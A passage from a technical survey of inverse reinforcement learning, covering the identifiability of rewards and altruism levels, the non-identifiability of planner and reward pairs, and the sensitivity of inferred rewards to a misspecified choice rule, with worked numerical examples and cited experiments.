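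*Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) later extended the idea to agents that have both an object goal and a signed weight on the other's reward. Each agent in a "Social MDP" also has to estimate the other's goals while they interact. In the submitted version of the paper, the inferred weights had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ones over 98 simulated scenarios, compared with 0.78 for Ullman and colleagues' model. The test somewhat favoured Social MDPs, since the simulated agents planned as Social MDPs assume.

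### A weight for every agent

The two models above come with a short list of possible goals. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask when demonstrations determine the weights if the rewards can be almost anything. Each agent $i$ has an *intrinsic reward* $r_i$, which depends on the state and its own action, and an *altruism level* $\lambda_i$. In a group $g$ of $n$ agents, the reward it pursues is

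$$R_{g,i}=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\,k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k),$$

its own intrinsic reward plus $\lambda_i$ times the average of everybody else's. At $\lambda_i=0$ the agent is selfish, and at 1 it values the others' average welfare as much as its own. If every agent has a level of −1, the rewards sum to zero and one agent's gain is always the others' loss. If every agent has a level of $n-1$, they all pursue the same total.

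An agent's best action depends on what the others will do. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which every agent follows a softmax policy based on the average value of its actions, given the others' policies. No agent can then improve its return, including the usual bonus for randomness, by changing only its own policy.

They also state that this equilibrium is unique for given rewards, but some games have more than one. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they pick the same one of two doors and 0 otherwise. With a rationality constant of 3, this game has equilibria in which both agents pick the left door 93%, 50% or 7% of the time. The identification results don't need uniqueness, because they concern which rewards fit the observed policies. Predicting behaviour from a reward does require knowing which equilibrium the agents will play.

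### What a second group adds

From the point of view of one agent, the others are part of the environment. For two agents $i$ and $k$, the formula that Cao and colleagues proved for a single agent gains one term:

$$\frac1\beta\log\pi_i(a\mid s)=r_i(s,a)+\lambda_i\,\bar r_k(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_i(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-V_i(s).$$

The new term contains $\bar r_k(s)$, the average intrinsic reward that agent $k$ collects in state $s$. The transition probabilities $T_i$ average over $k$'s possible actions. Agent $i$'s present action doesn't change $\bar r_k(s)$, so in this model $i$ helps $k$ by steering towards states where $k$ will do well.

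Even an analyst who knows every altruism level cannot determine the rewards. The values $V_i$ remain free, so the policies fix the reward each agent pursues only up to potential shaping, which leaves at least one free number per state for each agent. Villin and Dimitrakakis state this result for the intrinsic rewards. However, when altruism levels differ from 0, shaping one agent's intrinsic reward also changes the rewards the others pursue, and an exact match generally needs a further correction that depends only on the state.

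An analyst who doesn't know the levels can learn almost nothing about them from a single pair of agents. The analyst can choose nearly any $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_k$, choose any values, and solve the two equations for intrinsic rewards that reproduce both policies exactly. The solution can fail when $\lambda_i \lambda_k = 1$. The kind visitor and the spiteful one are a small example of this.

Villin and Dimitrakakis resolve it by watching the same agent in two groups, much as a second environment can help in single-agent IRL. Let $T^{g}_{a}$ be the table of transition probabilities when agent $i$ takes action $a$ and its companions in group $g$ follow their policies. The condition is that

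$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for the value of each state in each group. Its rank is always below $2|S|$, because adding a constant to every value in one group and subtracting it from every value in the other has no net effect. The condition therefore requires that only this constant remain free. If the companions behave identically in both groups, the two halves of the matrix are equal, the rank is at most $|S|$, and the second group adds no information.

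For a selfish agent, the condition is enough to determine the intrinsic reward up to a constant. For an agent that cares about others, the analyst must also determine the others' rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem is that if each of $n+1$ agents appears in two groups that meet the condition, the policies determine every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, such as the three possible pairs of three agents.

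The theorem rests on the argument that a wrong altruism level would need a compensating error elsewhere. Raising $\lambda_i$ changes the term for the others' welfare by a different amount in each group, so one adjustment to $r_i$ cannot cancel the change in both. Rescaling the others' rewards would cancel it, but would mispredict the others' behavior.

This argument holds only if the other agents' welfare varies between states. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each have an intrinsic reward that is the same in every state, but 2 wants agent 1 to do well and 3 wants it to do badly. They treat agent 1 differently, so the rank condition can hold. But nothing agent 1 does can help or harm either of them, so it behaves the same way whether its altruism level is 5 or −5. The theorem therefore has an exception when the other agents' intrinsic rewards are constant. If those rewards vary only a little, the altruism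 level may be identifiable in principle, but estimating it may still require an enormous log.

The theorem also assumes that the rationality constant is known, and the model uses the same constant for all agents. If Ben makes fewer random choices than the analyst assumes, his inferred likes and dislikes will be too large, and the inferred concern for him will be too small. As with the lounge, this error affects the size of the weight but not its sign.

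### Two ways to estimate the weights

The rank condition is hard to check when the log is finite and the rationality constant is unknown. Villin and Dimitrakakis instead use Bayesian methods, which start with a prior over rewards and altruism levels and return a sample of plausible combinations of the two.

Their *direct reward posterior* computes the equilibrium for each candidate combination and calculates how probable the demonstrations are under it. Their *policy-oriented reward posterior* first infers plausible policies from the demonstrations, without reference to rewards. It then favors rewards under which those policies are close to an equilibrium. One measure of closeness, the *imitation gap*, is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy. Another, the *policy stability gap*, takes less computation and compares each agent's policy with its softmax response to the others.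 The second method allows for departures from equilibrium, but rewards that make the policies an exact equilibrium still score best.

The main test used randomly generated games with 512 states, five actions and three players at a time from a pool of four. Each method received 200 runs of 1,000 steps, either from one group of three or divided among all four possible groups. The table shows the mean squared error in the altruism levels, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

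| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two earlier multi-agent IRL methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to the altruism model but not to several groups, so the fair comparison is in the last column. For the best method, adding groups reduced the error in the altruism levels by more than 90% and the error in the intrinsic rewards by about 86%.

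The direct method's low error with one group is surprising, because nearly any altruism levels can fit a single group if the rewards are unrestricted. Here they were restricted, because the program passes every intrinsic reward through a sigmoid that keeps it between 0 and 1, and the prior gives some rewards higher probability than others. These restrictions must have resolved much of the ambiguity in the demonstrations. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards nearly flat in a further test, the estimates of the intrinsic rewards became no better than guesses.

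The direct method was also slower, taking 6,200 seconds compared with 384 for the policy-oriented method with the stability gap. In smaller games with four players, its results got worse with more demonstrations, probably because the equilibria became harder to fit.

### Kindness from the wrong reward

The second experiment used a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which two of three chefs work each shift. One chef is intrinsically rewarded for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All are slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, and may, for example, block the pot. Each method inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards from 1,000 runs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that pursued the inferred rewards at altruism levels from −8 to 8, and compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and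 with one that knew the true rewards.

| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability gap, three groups | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Stability gap, one group | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one group | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the demonstrations | – | – | 0.548 |

The last column matters most because a program that always guessed an altruism level of 0 would never have been wrong by more than 0.25 in this kitchen, but could still have made a bad partner. With three groups, the AI partner behaved almost like the one that knew the true rewards, even at levels of altruism far above any in the demonstrations. With MAMQL's rewards, raising the partner's altruism didn't make the chef better off and sometimes made things worse for the chef.

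Suppose an analyst mistakes a spiteful visitor for a kind one and concludes that Ben likes company. A robot that is itself indifferent to company visits Ben half the time if it gives this inferred reward a weight of 0, 73.1% of the time with a weight of 1, and 88.1% with a weight of 2. Ben loses 1 with each visit, so he is worse off the more weight the robot gives to his supposed welfare.

All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated agents in equilibrium, and the programs were given the transition probabilities. The results are good evidence that a program can separate altruism from intrinsic rewards by observing several groups when the model is right, but they don't show how well the method would work on people.

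### When agents misjudge one another

The altruism model assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for agents familiar with each other, and point out that otherwise the agents' behaviour would change as they learned. The model can go wrong when this assumption is false, for example when a kind demonstrator wrongly believes that Ben likes company.

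This demonstrator has $\lambda=1$ and $t=0$, and approaches both Ann and Ben 73.1% of the time. The analyst knows from Ben's own choices that he dislikes company, and wrongly assumes that the demonstrator knows it too. This gives the equations $t+\lambda=1$ for Ann and $t-\lambda=1$ for Ben, so $t=1$ and $\lambda=0$. The analyst concludes that the demonstrator, who is in fact kind, enjoys company and doesn't care about either of them. If the analyst had watched only the visits to Ben and assumed that $t=0$, the inferred weight would be −1, and the demonstrator would seem to want to make Ben worse off. In either case, more runs of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

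If the demonstrator discovers its mistake halfway through the log, its rate of visits to Ben falls from 73.1% to 26.9%. An analyst who pools the two halves finds a 50% rate and infers that $t$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.5. Comparing early runs with late ones would reveal the change.

The robots in Tejwani and colleagues' simulations have to work out what the others want. In one scene, a red robot moves a watering can towards the tree that a yellow robot wants to water. If the yellow robot doesn't consider that the red one might have a social goal, it only follows the red robot. If it does, it recognises the help and goes to meet the red robot. The yellow robot wants to water the tree in both cases, so an analyst who ignored its beliefs about the red robot could misread its behaviour.

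Without the assumption of shared knowledge, the original ambiguity returns. The demonstrator's behaviour depends on $\lambda$ times what it *believes* Ben's reward to be. Ben's choices reveal his reward but not the demonstrator's belief about it, so they no longer determine the sign of $\lambda$.

*MuMA-ToM* (2024), a set of 900 questions about 225 simulated household interactions, separates three unknowns: what an agent believes about the physical world, whether it wants to help or hinder another agent, and what it believes the other agent's goal is. Each question is about one of these and supplies assumptions about the other two. For example, an observer who doesn't know what David wants can still infer what Sarah thinks he wants, given that she is trying to help him. A log of demonstrations doesn't come with such assumptions, so the analyst needs other evidence of what the demonstrator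 knew, such as whether it had seen the other agent leave the room.

The model's other strong assumption is that an agent is equally altruistic towards everybody. In people, $\lambda$ falls as social distance grows, according to earlier findings cited by Qi and colleagues. Suppose a demonstrator with no taste for company puts a weight of 1 on the welfare of Ann, a friend, and 0 on that of Ben, a stranger who dislikes company. Approaching Ann is then worth 1 to the demonstrator, and approaching Ben is worth 0. A single weight fits both values perfectly, with $t=\lambda=0.5$, so the analyst would wrongly predict that the demonstrator goes out of its way to avoid strangers who dislike company even more than Ben does. Observing the demonstrator with a stranger who likes company would expose the error, because the fitted model predicts a value of 1 for approaching that person and the true value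 is 0.

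## Assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses

Every inference so far has relied on a rule that links the reward to behaviour, usually a softmax policy with a positive rationality constant. If the analyst doesn't know the rule, even the sign of the reward is uncertain. In the three-cell example, the helper steps toward the person 73.1% of the time. So does a contrarian, a demonstrator that would rather not reach people but tends to choose the worse of its options. Its reward is $-1$ for the person and 0 for the hazard, and its rationality constant is $-1$, so the two minus signs cancel in the softmax formula.

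The tie also holds over several steps. If we negate both $\beta$ and the reward in any environment, every $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ changes sign too, so $\beta Q(s,a)$ stays the same. Adding a third option or removing the hazard separated the helper from the avoider, but neither change can determine the sign of $\beta$. A robot that competently pursued the contrarian's reward would keep away from everybody.

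### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general. They call the rule a *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume that the analyst knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so only the split between planner and reward is unknown.

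Behaviour alone does not restrict the reward at all, because any reward is compatible with the policy $\pi$ if the planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. The hospital robot's log is therefore compatible with a reward for helping people, for harming them or for blocking the lift. If an assistant has to act without knowing the reward, then whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

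When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to pairs of a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into actions. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they find three pairs with very short programs that nobody would want an analyst to choose.

| Planner | Reward | What the demonstrator wants |
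|---|---|---|
| ignores the reward and follows $\pi$ | 0 everywhere | nothing |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise | to do exactly what it does |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise | to do anything else |

Each of these pairs needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. The turn reward in the corridor, combined with a softmax planner, was similar to the pair in the middle row.

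The argument also holds only if the intended pair, which matches our own judgements about what people want and what mistakes they make, is longer than these three. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. A full account of human bias would have to explain details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

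Finally, every pair $(p,R)$ produces the same policy as its negation $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. The two pairs also have almost the same description length. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how well they choose, and cannot get these from observation.

Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages in which operations such as negating a reward are short. Other measures of simplicity don't pick out the intended pair either. A penalty on running time doesn't rule out the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an analyst could still meet the requirement by using one of them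 in half of the states and another in the rest.

### How much the replies achieve

The conjecture about length is the weakest part of the argument. A person's preferences could be very complex and still be part of the shortest program that produces their behaviour. All three short pairs contain a program for the policy, and if the shortest such program computes the person's actions from their preferences, the intended pair is about as short as those three. The evidence about chocolate and wine shows that the intended pair is long, but not that a shorter program would produce the same behaviour. I find the disagreements about rationality more persuasive, because two observers can agree on everything a person does and still disagree about which actions were mistakes. The argument from the negated twin doesn't depend on this conjecture, because "take the largest; person = $+1$" and "take the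 smallest; person = $-1$" are equally long instructions.

An analyst can exclude the twin by assuming that people are at least roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to this, since they claim only that the assumption can't come from the data. The assumption is modest for a nurse who reaches the right patients all day, but it doesn't identify the nurse's smaller mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A roughly rational student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

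Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, so they can learn a single planner from many tasks with different rewards. The negated twin also satisfies this assumption, so they further assume either that the analyst knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they train a neural network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrations.

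They tested this on 8,000 policies in random 14-by-14 grids. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, half of them with softmax noise. These included demonstrators that were short-sighted, overconfident, or prone to giving in to nearby temptations. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
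|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a softmax demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

From Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, we would expect the version with neither assumption to fail, as it did. Its failure did not show in its predictions. When the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

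A neural network plans only approximately, which makes the inferred reward less accurate. For an optimal demonstrator, the inferred reward was worth 98.1% of the maximum with an exact planner and 86.9% with the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results seem more favourable to learning, because the exact planner achieved only 8.7% with a softmax demonstrator and averaged 71.9% over all twelve kinds of demonstrator. For real people, I would worry more about the assumption that the planner is shared across tasks, because the same nurse may be careful about medicines and very bad at estimating time. The known rewards also have to come from somebody's judgement of what people want.

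Examining how a demonstrator computes its choices can sometimes show whether it has a given reward or the opposite one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same move. If Alice were a program, an analyst could check whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. In a brain, the analyst would first have to find out what each signal represents.

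Asking Alice would also help if she answers honestly and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say they value can change with the order of the questions.

### Mistaking delay for indifference

An analyst can be right that people are roughly rational and still be badly wrong about one habit. Suppose a nurse has nine days to take an online course. The tedium is worth $-1$ to her on the day she takes it, finishing is worth 4 to her afterward, and finishing sooner is very slightly better. A perfectly rational nurse would take the course on the first day, but this nurse counts everything after today at half its value. On each of the first eight mornings, taking the course that day is worth $-1+\tfrac12\times4=1$ to her, and planning to take it the next day is worth $\tfrac12\times(4-1)=1.5$. She therefore puts it off until the ninth day, when the only alternative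 is never to take it.

An analyst models the nurse as a softmax agent with a rationality constant of 1 who expects to choose perfectly from the next day on. If finishing the course is worth 4 to her, working and waiting are about equally good until the last day, so the probability of eight delays in a row is $0.5^8=0.4\%$. If finishing is worth nothing, waiting is better by 1 each day and the probability is $0.731^8=8.2\%$. The delays therefore favour indifference by 21 to 1. When she takes the course on the last day, the odds in favour of indifference fall only to 6 to 1. An analyst who knew her habit would conclude from the last day alone that finishing is worth more than 2 to her.

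### When a wrong rule still gives an acceptable reward

Some mistakes about the rule do no harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate work out which ones. Let $f$ be the rule that the analyst assumes and $g$ the rule that the demonstrator follows, so that each turns a reward into a policy. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward $R_h$ with

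$$f(R_h)=g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. They count $R_h$ as acceptable if it ranks all policies in the same order as $R^*$, or, on a weaker standard, if it has the same optimal policies. The assumed rule $f$ is *robust* to $g$ under these conditions:

- Every reward that fits the demonstrator's policy is acceptable.
- Every reward that fits would also be acceptable if the demonstrator really followed $f$.
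- The demonstrator never produces a policy that is impossible under $f$.
- The two rules are different.

The avoider that went to the person in all 100 runs violated the condition about impossible policies, because no finite reward makes a softmax agent repeat one choice forever.

Skalse and Abate prove that, if the assumed rule $f$ gives acceptable rewards when it is correct, it is robust to the demonstrator's actual rule $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some harmless change $t$ to the reward. That is, the demonstrator must act as $f$ would if the reward were $t(R)$. If the goal is to preserve the ranking of policies, the harmless changes are potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution, multiplication by a positive number, and combinations of these. A rationality constant of the wrong size is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, but one with the wrong sign reverses the ranking.

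The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates at least moderate errors, according to the summary that Skalse and Abate wrote for AIhub. The model assumes that all later choices will be perfect, so its most frequent actions are always the optimal ones. If the real demonstrator's most frequent actions are also the optimal ones, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, which meets the weaker standard whatever pattern the mistakes follow. Suppose a demonstrator steps toward the person in 90% of its runs, however strong its preference. The analyst will infer a gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ between the person and the hazard, which may be the wrong size but has the right sign. The assumption that demonstrators are always optimal is much more fragile, and the maximum causal entropy model lies in between.

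None of these three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities, and analysts often choose the discount factor arbitrarily. Suppose a robot can go to a charger for an immediate reward of 1, or to a person for a reward of 2 that arrives two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted reward for going to the person is $2\times0.25=0.5$, so the robot goes there in 37.8% of its runs. An analyst who knows the charger's reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will solve $0.81x=0.5$ and infer that the reward for going to the person is 0.62, less than the reward for going to the charger. If the two were equally close, the robot would go to the person 73.1% of the time, but the analyst would predict 40.5%.

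### How large the error can get

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the assumed choice rule causes only a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the rule by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and assumed policies, which is 0 for identical policies and 0.11 between an agent that takes one of two actions 73.1% of the time and one that chooses by tossing a coin. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred ones $\tilde\theta$.

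When actions are continuous, like steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the rule can push this squared distance above half its maximum. Hong and colleagues prove this by constructing a demonstrator that favours tiny intervals around the logged actions. The intervals contain all the data but are so narrow that the policy hardly changes. The researchers consider this case unlikely in practice because the bias has to match the log.

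They also prove a reassuring bound. Averaged over possible logs,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the true policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity: as the reward parameters change, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards at a rate of at least $c$. An action may not become less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple three-by-three grid can violate this.

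If the only mistake is the discount factor, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors near 0.9, this is about 400 times the error in the discount factor. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1, the analyst would have to know the discount factor to within 0.00025. The real divergence may be far smaller, but the bound offers little comfort at the errors that analysts are likely to make.

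The experiments were more encouraging. In three small grids with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a distant goal worth 3, a program inferred the goal's reward from demonstrators that underestimated either the risk of slipping or the importance of the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it inferred the position of the landing pad. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than in proportion to the error in the assumed rule of choice.

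Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad. They trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true rule. As they mixed more of this policy into the assumed rule, the estimate of the pad's position improved. This is decent evidence that better models of people lead to better reward estimates when the analyst is estimating a single number. It doesn't show whether they help distinguish a helper from an avoider, because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best.

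Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this assumption fails in most real problems. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between rewards. Multiplying a reward by 100 puts it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negation are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They instead pick the smallest of all the versions of each reward that differ by shaping and redistribution, scale it to length 1, and halve the distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1. In the three-cell example, the helper's reward and the avoider's both reduce to $(0.5,-0.5)$ before scaling, so the distance between them is 0, while the helper's reward is at a distance of 1 from its negation. A guarantee that this distance is small would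 therefore protect a hospital from a robot that does the opposite of what it should, but not from one that is indifferent to people.

Their conclusion is that very mild errors in the rule can lead to very large errors in the reward. A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01 shows how this can happen. Consider a reward of 900 for reaching a person and $-100$ for every later step beside them, and suppose that the robot never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.90, the total is

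$$900-100\times\frac{0.90}{1-0.90}=0,$$

so an analyst who assumes 0.90 can add this reward or its negation to any candidate without affecting the fit. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the total is $-111$ for this reward and $+111$ for its negation. The analyst's candidates then include both a strong aversion to people and a strong attraction to them. Larger numbers of the same kind push the two candidates toward opposite ends of the scale, so at least one of them is about half the scale or more from the true reward, however small the error in the discount factor.

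Rewards in the hundreds that almost cancel are not very plausible as human preferences. Hong and colleagues cap the size of rewards, which prevents the error from growing in this way. The two papers therefore differ largely in which rewards they allow, and a slightly wrong rule is less of a risk for an analyst who has good reason to allow only small or simple rewards. Skalse's 2025 Oxford thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brings the results on ties and on wrong rules into one framework. It also covers restricting the set of rewards and using rewards learned in one environment in another. Skalse expects some misspecification to remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

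### What a correct rule is worth

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to compare eight departures from perfect rationality, including softmax noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They found that treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. In many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed softmax noise.

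If the observer assumes the correct choice rule, a bias could make demonstrations more informative. In one test, a simulated driver merged into traffic under one of four possible rewards. A driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver that planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed. An observer who knew how far ahead this driver planned could, on average, narrow the four rewards down to about two.

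Chan and colleagues used simulated demonstrators because a test on people would need an independent record of what those people wanted. An experimenter who inferred people's wants from their choices or answers would already have assumed a rule connecting the two.

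## Evidence and assumptions that separate the candidates

A softmax policy determines the reward only up to one free number per state, because an action can be attractive either for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Observing agents with the same reward under different conditions can separate these two explanations.

### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose two agents share a reward but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Let $\pi$, $v$, $T$ and $\gamma$ describe the first agent's policy, values, transitions and discount factor, and let the same letters with a tilde describe the second's. Cao and colleagues write the reward once in terms of each agent and set the two expressions equal:

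$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')=\lambda\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)+\tilde v(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s').$$

The observer knows everything here except the values $v$ and $\tilde v$. That makes $2|S|$ unknown numbers, with one linear equation for every action in every state. The equations can never fix the overall level of the reward, because a constant added to every reward only adds a constant to each agent's values. They determine everything else exactly when

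$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde T_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma T_{a_{|A|}} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde T_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1,$$

where $T_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$. In words, no change to the two agents' values may leave all the equations satisfied except a shift by constants. The condition has the same form as the one for an agent observed in two groups.

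Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, if any single reward fits both. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) credit Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022), who studied several experts, with extending this result into a linear-algebra test. The test uses a matrix that contains only transitions and discount factors, so an analyst can check it before collecting any demonstrations. The two experts can be different people, such as a patient nurse and a hurried one, as long as they want the same things. If they don't, often no single reward will fit both, because there are usually more equations than unknowns.

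In the simulation by Cao and colleagues described earlier, ten states and five actions give 50 equations for 20 unknown values. Their program recovered the true reward up to a constant once it also fitted the policy for a second discount factor.

### What has to change for the helper and the avoider

A new environment doesn't always separate the candidates. Suppose the floor of the three-cell example becomes slippery, so that one step in ten slides the wrong way. For the helper, stepping toward the person is now worth 0.9 and stepping toward the hazard 0.1. For the avoider, the values are $-0.1$ and $-0.9$. The gap is 0.8 for both agents, so each steps toward the person 69% of the time. No other slipping rate would separate them, because every run still ends at the person or the hazard, and the helper gets 1 more than the avoider at either.

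This is consistent with the theorem, because the slippery floor fails the rank condition. If the agent returns to the middle after each visit and chooses again, forever, there are three states, so the rank has to be 5. But the matrix has only four different rows, two for the steps out of the middle and two for the returns from the sides, so its rank is at most 4. Changing the slipping rate or the discount factor changes the numbers in these rows but doesn't add a fifth.

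Letting the agent wait in the middle adds a fifth row. This separates the helper from the original avoider if waiting and returning are worth 0 to both, but not from an avoider that also gets a reward of 1.11 each time it returns to the middle. A slippery floor can't separate these two either, but a second discount factor brings the rank to 5. The table shows how often each agent chooses each option in the middle cell, with a rationality constant of 1.

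| Discount factor | Agent | Person | Hazard | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Helper | 0.448 | 0.165 | 0.387 |
| 0.9 | Avoider that likes returning | 0.448 | 0.165 | 0.387 |
| 0.5 | Helper | 0.496 | 0.182 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | Avoider that likes returning | 0.439 | 0.162 | 0.399 |

The agent receives the reward for returning one step after it sets out. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward is worth $0.9\times1.11=1$ at departure, which exactly offsets the avoider's lower rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 0.56, so the avoider waits more often.

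The two discount factors also need to be far enough apart. An observer who starts from even odds and watches the helper with a discount factor of 0.5 needs about 230 choices, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the helper's favour. If the second discount factor were 0.85, the observer would need about 19,000. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the matrix only barely meets the rank condition, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. The observer must also know both discount factors, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out that estimating a discount factor from choices takes further assumptions or information.

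### How many demonstrations the test takes

A single environment is enough if each run ends after one choice, staying put is an option, and the observer knows that staying is worth 0. The helper then stays in 21% of its runs and the avoider in 42%. Each run that ends at the person or the hazard multiplies the odds in favour of the helper by 1.36, and each stay roughly halves them. When the helper produces the data, the average gain in the logarithm of the odds is

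$$0.576\log\frac{0.576}{0.422}+0.212\log\frac{0.212}{0.422}+0.212\log\frac{0.212}{0.155}=0.0986$$

per demonstration, in units called nats. Odds of 20 to 1 require $\log 20=3.00$ nats, or about 30 demonstrations on average.

Individual records vary around this average. After $n$ runs with $k$ stays, the log odds in favour of the helper are $0.3106\,n-k$. In about one in twelve records of 30 runs, a helper stays ten or more times, and the record favours the avoider. With 100 runs, the chance that a helper's record favours the avoider is below 1%.

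The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how consistently the demonstrator chooses. With a rationality constant of 0.1 instead of 1, the same test takes about 2,700 demonstrations. If the demonstrator made no mistakes and the avoider split its runs evenly between the person and staying, five demonstrations would be enough. But an avoider that always breaks ties in favour of the person would be mistaken for a helper.

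### Choosing the experiments

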